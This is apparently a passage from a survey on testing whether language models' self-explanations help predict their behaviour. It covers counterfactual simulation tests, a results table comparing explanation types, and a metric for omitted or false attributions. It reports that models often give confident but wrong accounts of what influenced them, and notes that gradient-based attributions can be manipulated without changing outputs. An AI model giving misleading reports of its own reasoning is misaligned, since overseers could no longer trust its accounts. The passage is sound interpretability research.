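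An attribution is computed from the model's outputs or weights, but a written explanation is just more output, and no calculation ties it to the answer. Researchers therefore judge its content by whether it helps someone predict the model's answers to altered questions. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". That would be a poor policy, but if the statement is true, a reader can predict which harmless prompts the model will refuse and which harmful ones it will answer.

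The method follows Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, except that the predictor may be another language model instead of a person. The score is how much the explanation improves the predictor's accuracy. To stop the predictor from just solving the altered question, *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tells it in the prompt that the model being explained makes mistakes and that predicting the correct answer will not work.

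Hong and Roth (2026) ran this test in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using yes/no questions and three models, including GPT-4. They altered the questions in several ways, such as changing "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?". Explanations written after the answer raised a weaker predictor's accuracy by 0.315 on average and a stronger one's by 0.156. Step-by-step reasoning gave almost the same gains, and explanations also helped human participants. However, the predictors could decline to guess. On one set of questions, the weaker predictor was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, which is worse than random guessing, so part of its gain may come from guessing more often.

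Hong and Roth also compared attributions and written explanations on the same scale in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using questions about Wikipedia passages. They turned each attribution into a sentence, such as a statement that the model relied mainly on a certain passage. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
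|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top-scoring sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Single words, the usual output of an attribution method, didn't help the predictor, and neither did fluent wording. Step-by-step reasoning produced large gains, but they were mostly not specific to the explained model, since the reasoning also helped to predict other models. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage contained nothing about an "Office of Eastern Medicine". The predictor, which had guessed that the office was founded in 1890, then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. This fact about the passage would have helped it predict any competent model.

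*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) makes the strongest claim in favour of written explanations. The paper took its altered questions from data, such as records of heart-disease patients, instead of inventing them, and normalised the gain in prediction so that the measure stays useful as models become more capable. Explanations improved predictions for every model tested. The paper also reports that models benefit from privileged knowledge of themselves, which implies that their explanations contain information an outside observer couldn't have supplied. This is the most important evidence for explanatory content, because general knowledge of the task can't account for it.

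*Would this change your answer?* found the opposite for explanations of behaviour in more natural settings. Explanations from models not trained to explain themselves did not improve predictions when the predictor already had the full transcript. This held for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 397-billion-parameter one, with five predictors ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Models trained to explain themselves gave confident, specific accounts of what would change their behaviour, but these were often wrong. The paper suggests that its result may differ from the positive one because the tasks were different. If so, a good score on patient records is weak evidence that the same model can explain what it did in a long conversation.

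A narrower test asks only whether the model correctly reports what it used. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a model receives a question along with a piece of outside information that points to an answer, and ends its reply with a line listing what it relied on. The researchers determine separately whether the information influenced the answer. Leaving out an influence is an omission, and naming something that had none is a false attribution. The overall score is

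$$1-\tfrac12\,(\text{omission rate}+\text{false-attribution rate}).$$

A model that always reports "none" has an omission rate of 1 and a false-attribution rate of 0, so it scores 0.5. A model that always names everything also scores 0.5, and neither model's reports are informative. A score below 0.5 means that a reader who believes the reports does worse than one who ignores them. The measure therefore distinguishes misleading reports from uninformative ones, which most attribution metrics can't do.

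Models can be bad at reporting which inputs led to their answers. When *Beyond Unsafe Detection* asked models which user messages had led to an unsafe answer, about three-quarters of the messages they named were wrong. Their F1 score was 35.6, compared with 63.6 for a probe built for the task. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* compares the attribution for an answer with the attribution for the model's explanation of it, and treats a mismatch as a fault in the explanation. That check is only as reliable as the attributions, which an attacker may have manipulated.

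### The missing theory

No theorem yet shows when an explanation of a language model is informative. Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave text and language models to future research.

Some of this reasoning probably applies to language models too. A model's vocabulary is a finite set of embeddings with gaps between them, so one could add a function to the model that is zero at every embedding but has any desired slope there. This would change the model's gradients without changing its output on any text. Someone who knows nothing else about the model therefore can't learn anything from its gradient about its answers to real texts. The argument about SHAP is harder to apply because it assumes that no two inputs share a feature value, and texts often share words.

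Written explanations pose a different difficulty. To apply the framework, someone must be able to tell which models an explanation is true of and which it rules out. This is easy for the rule about the word "bomb" because the rule specifies the model's behaviour on every prompt, much like a perfect anchor that covers all inputs. But if a model's explanation is that it "considered the overall tone of the review", almost any model could fit that description.
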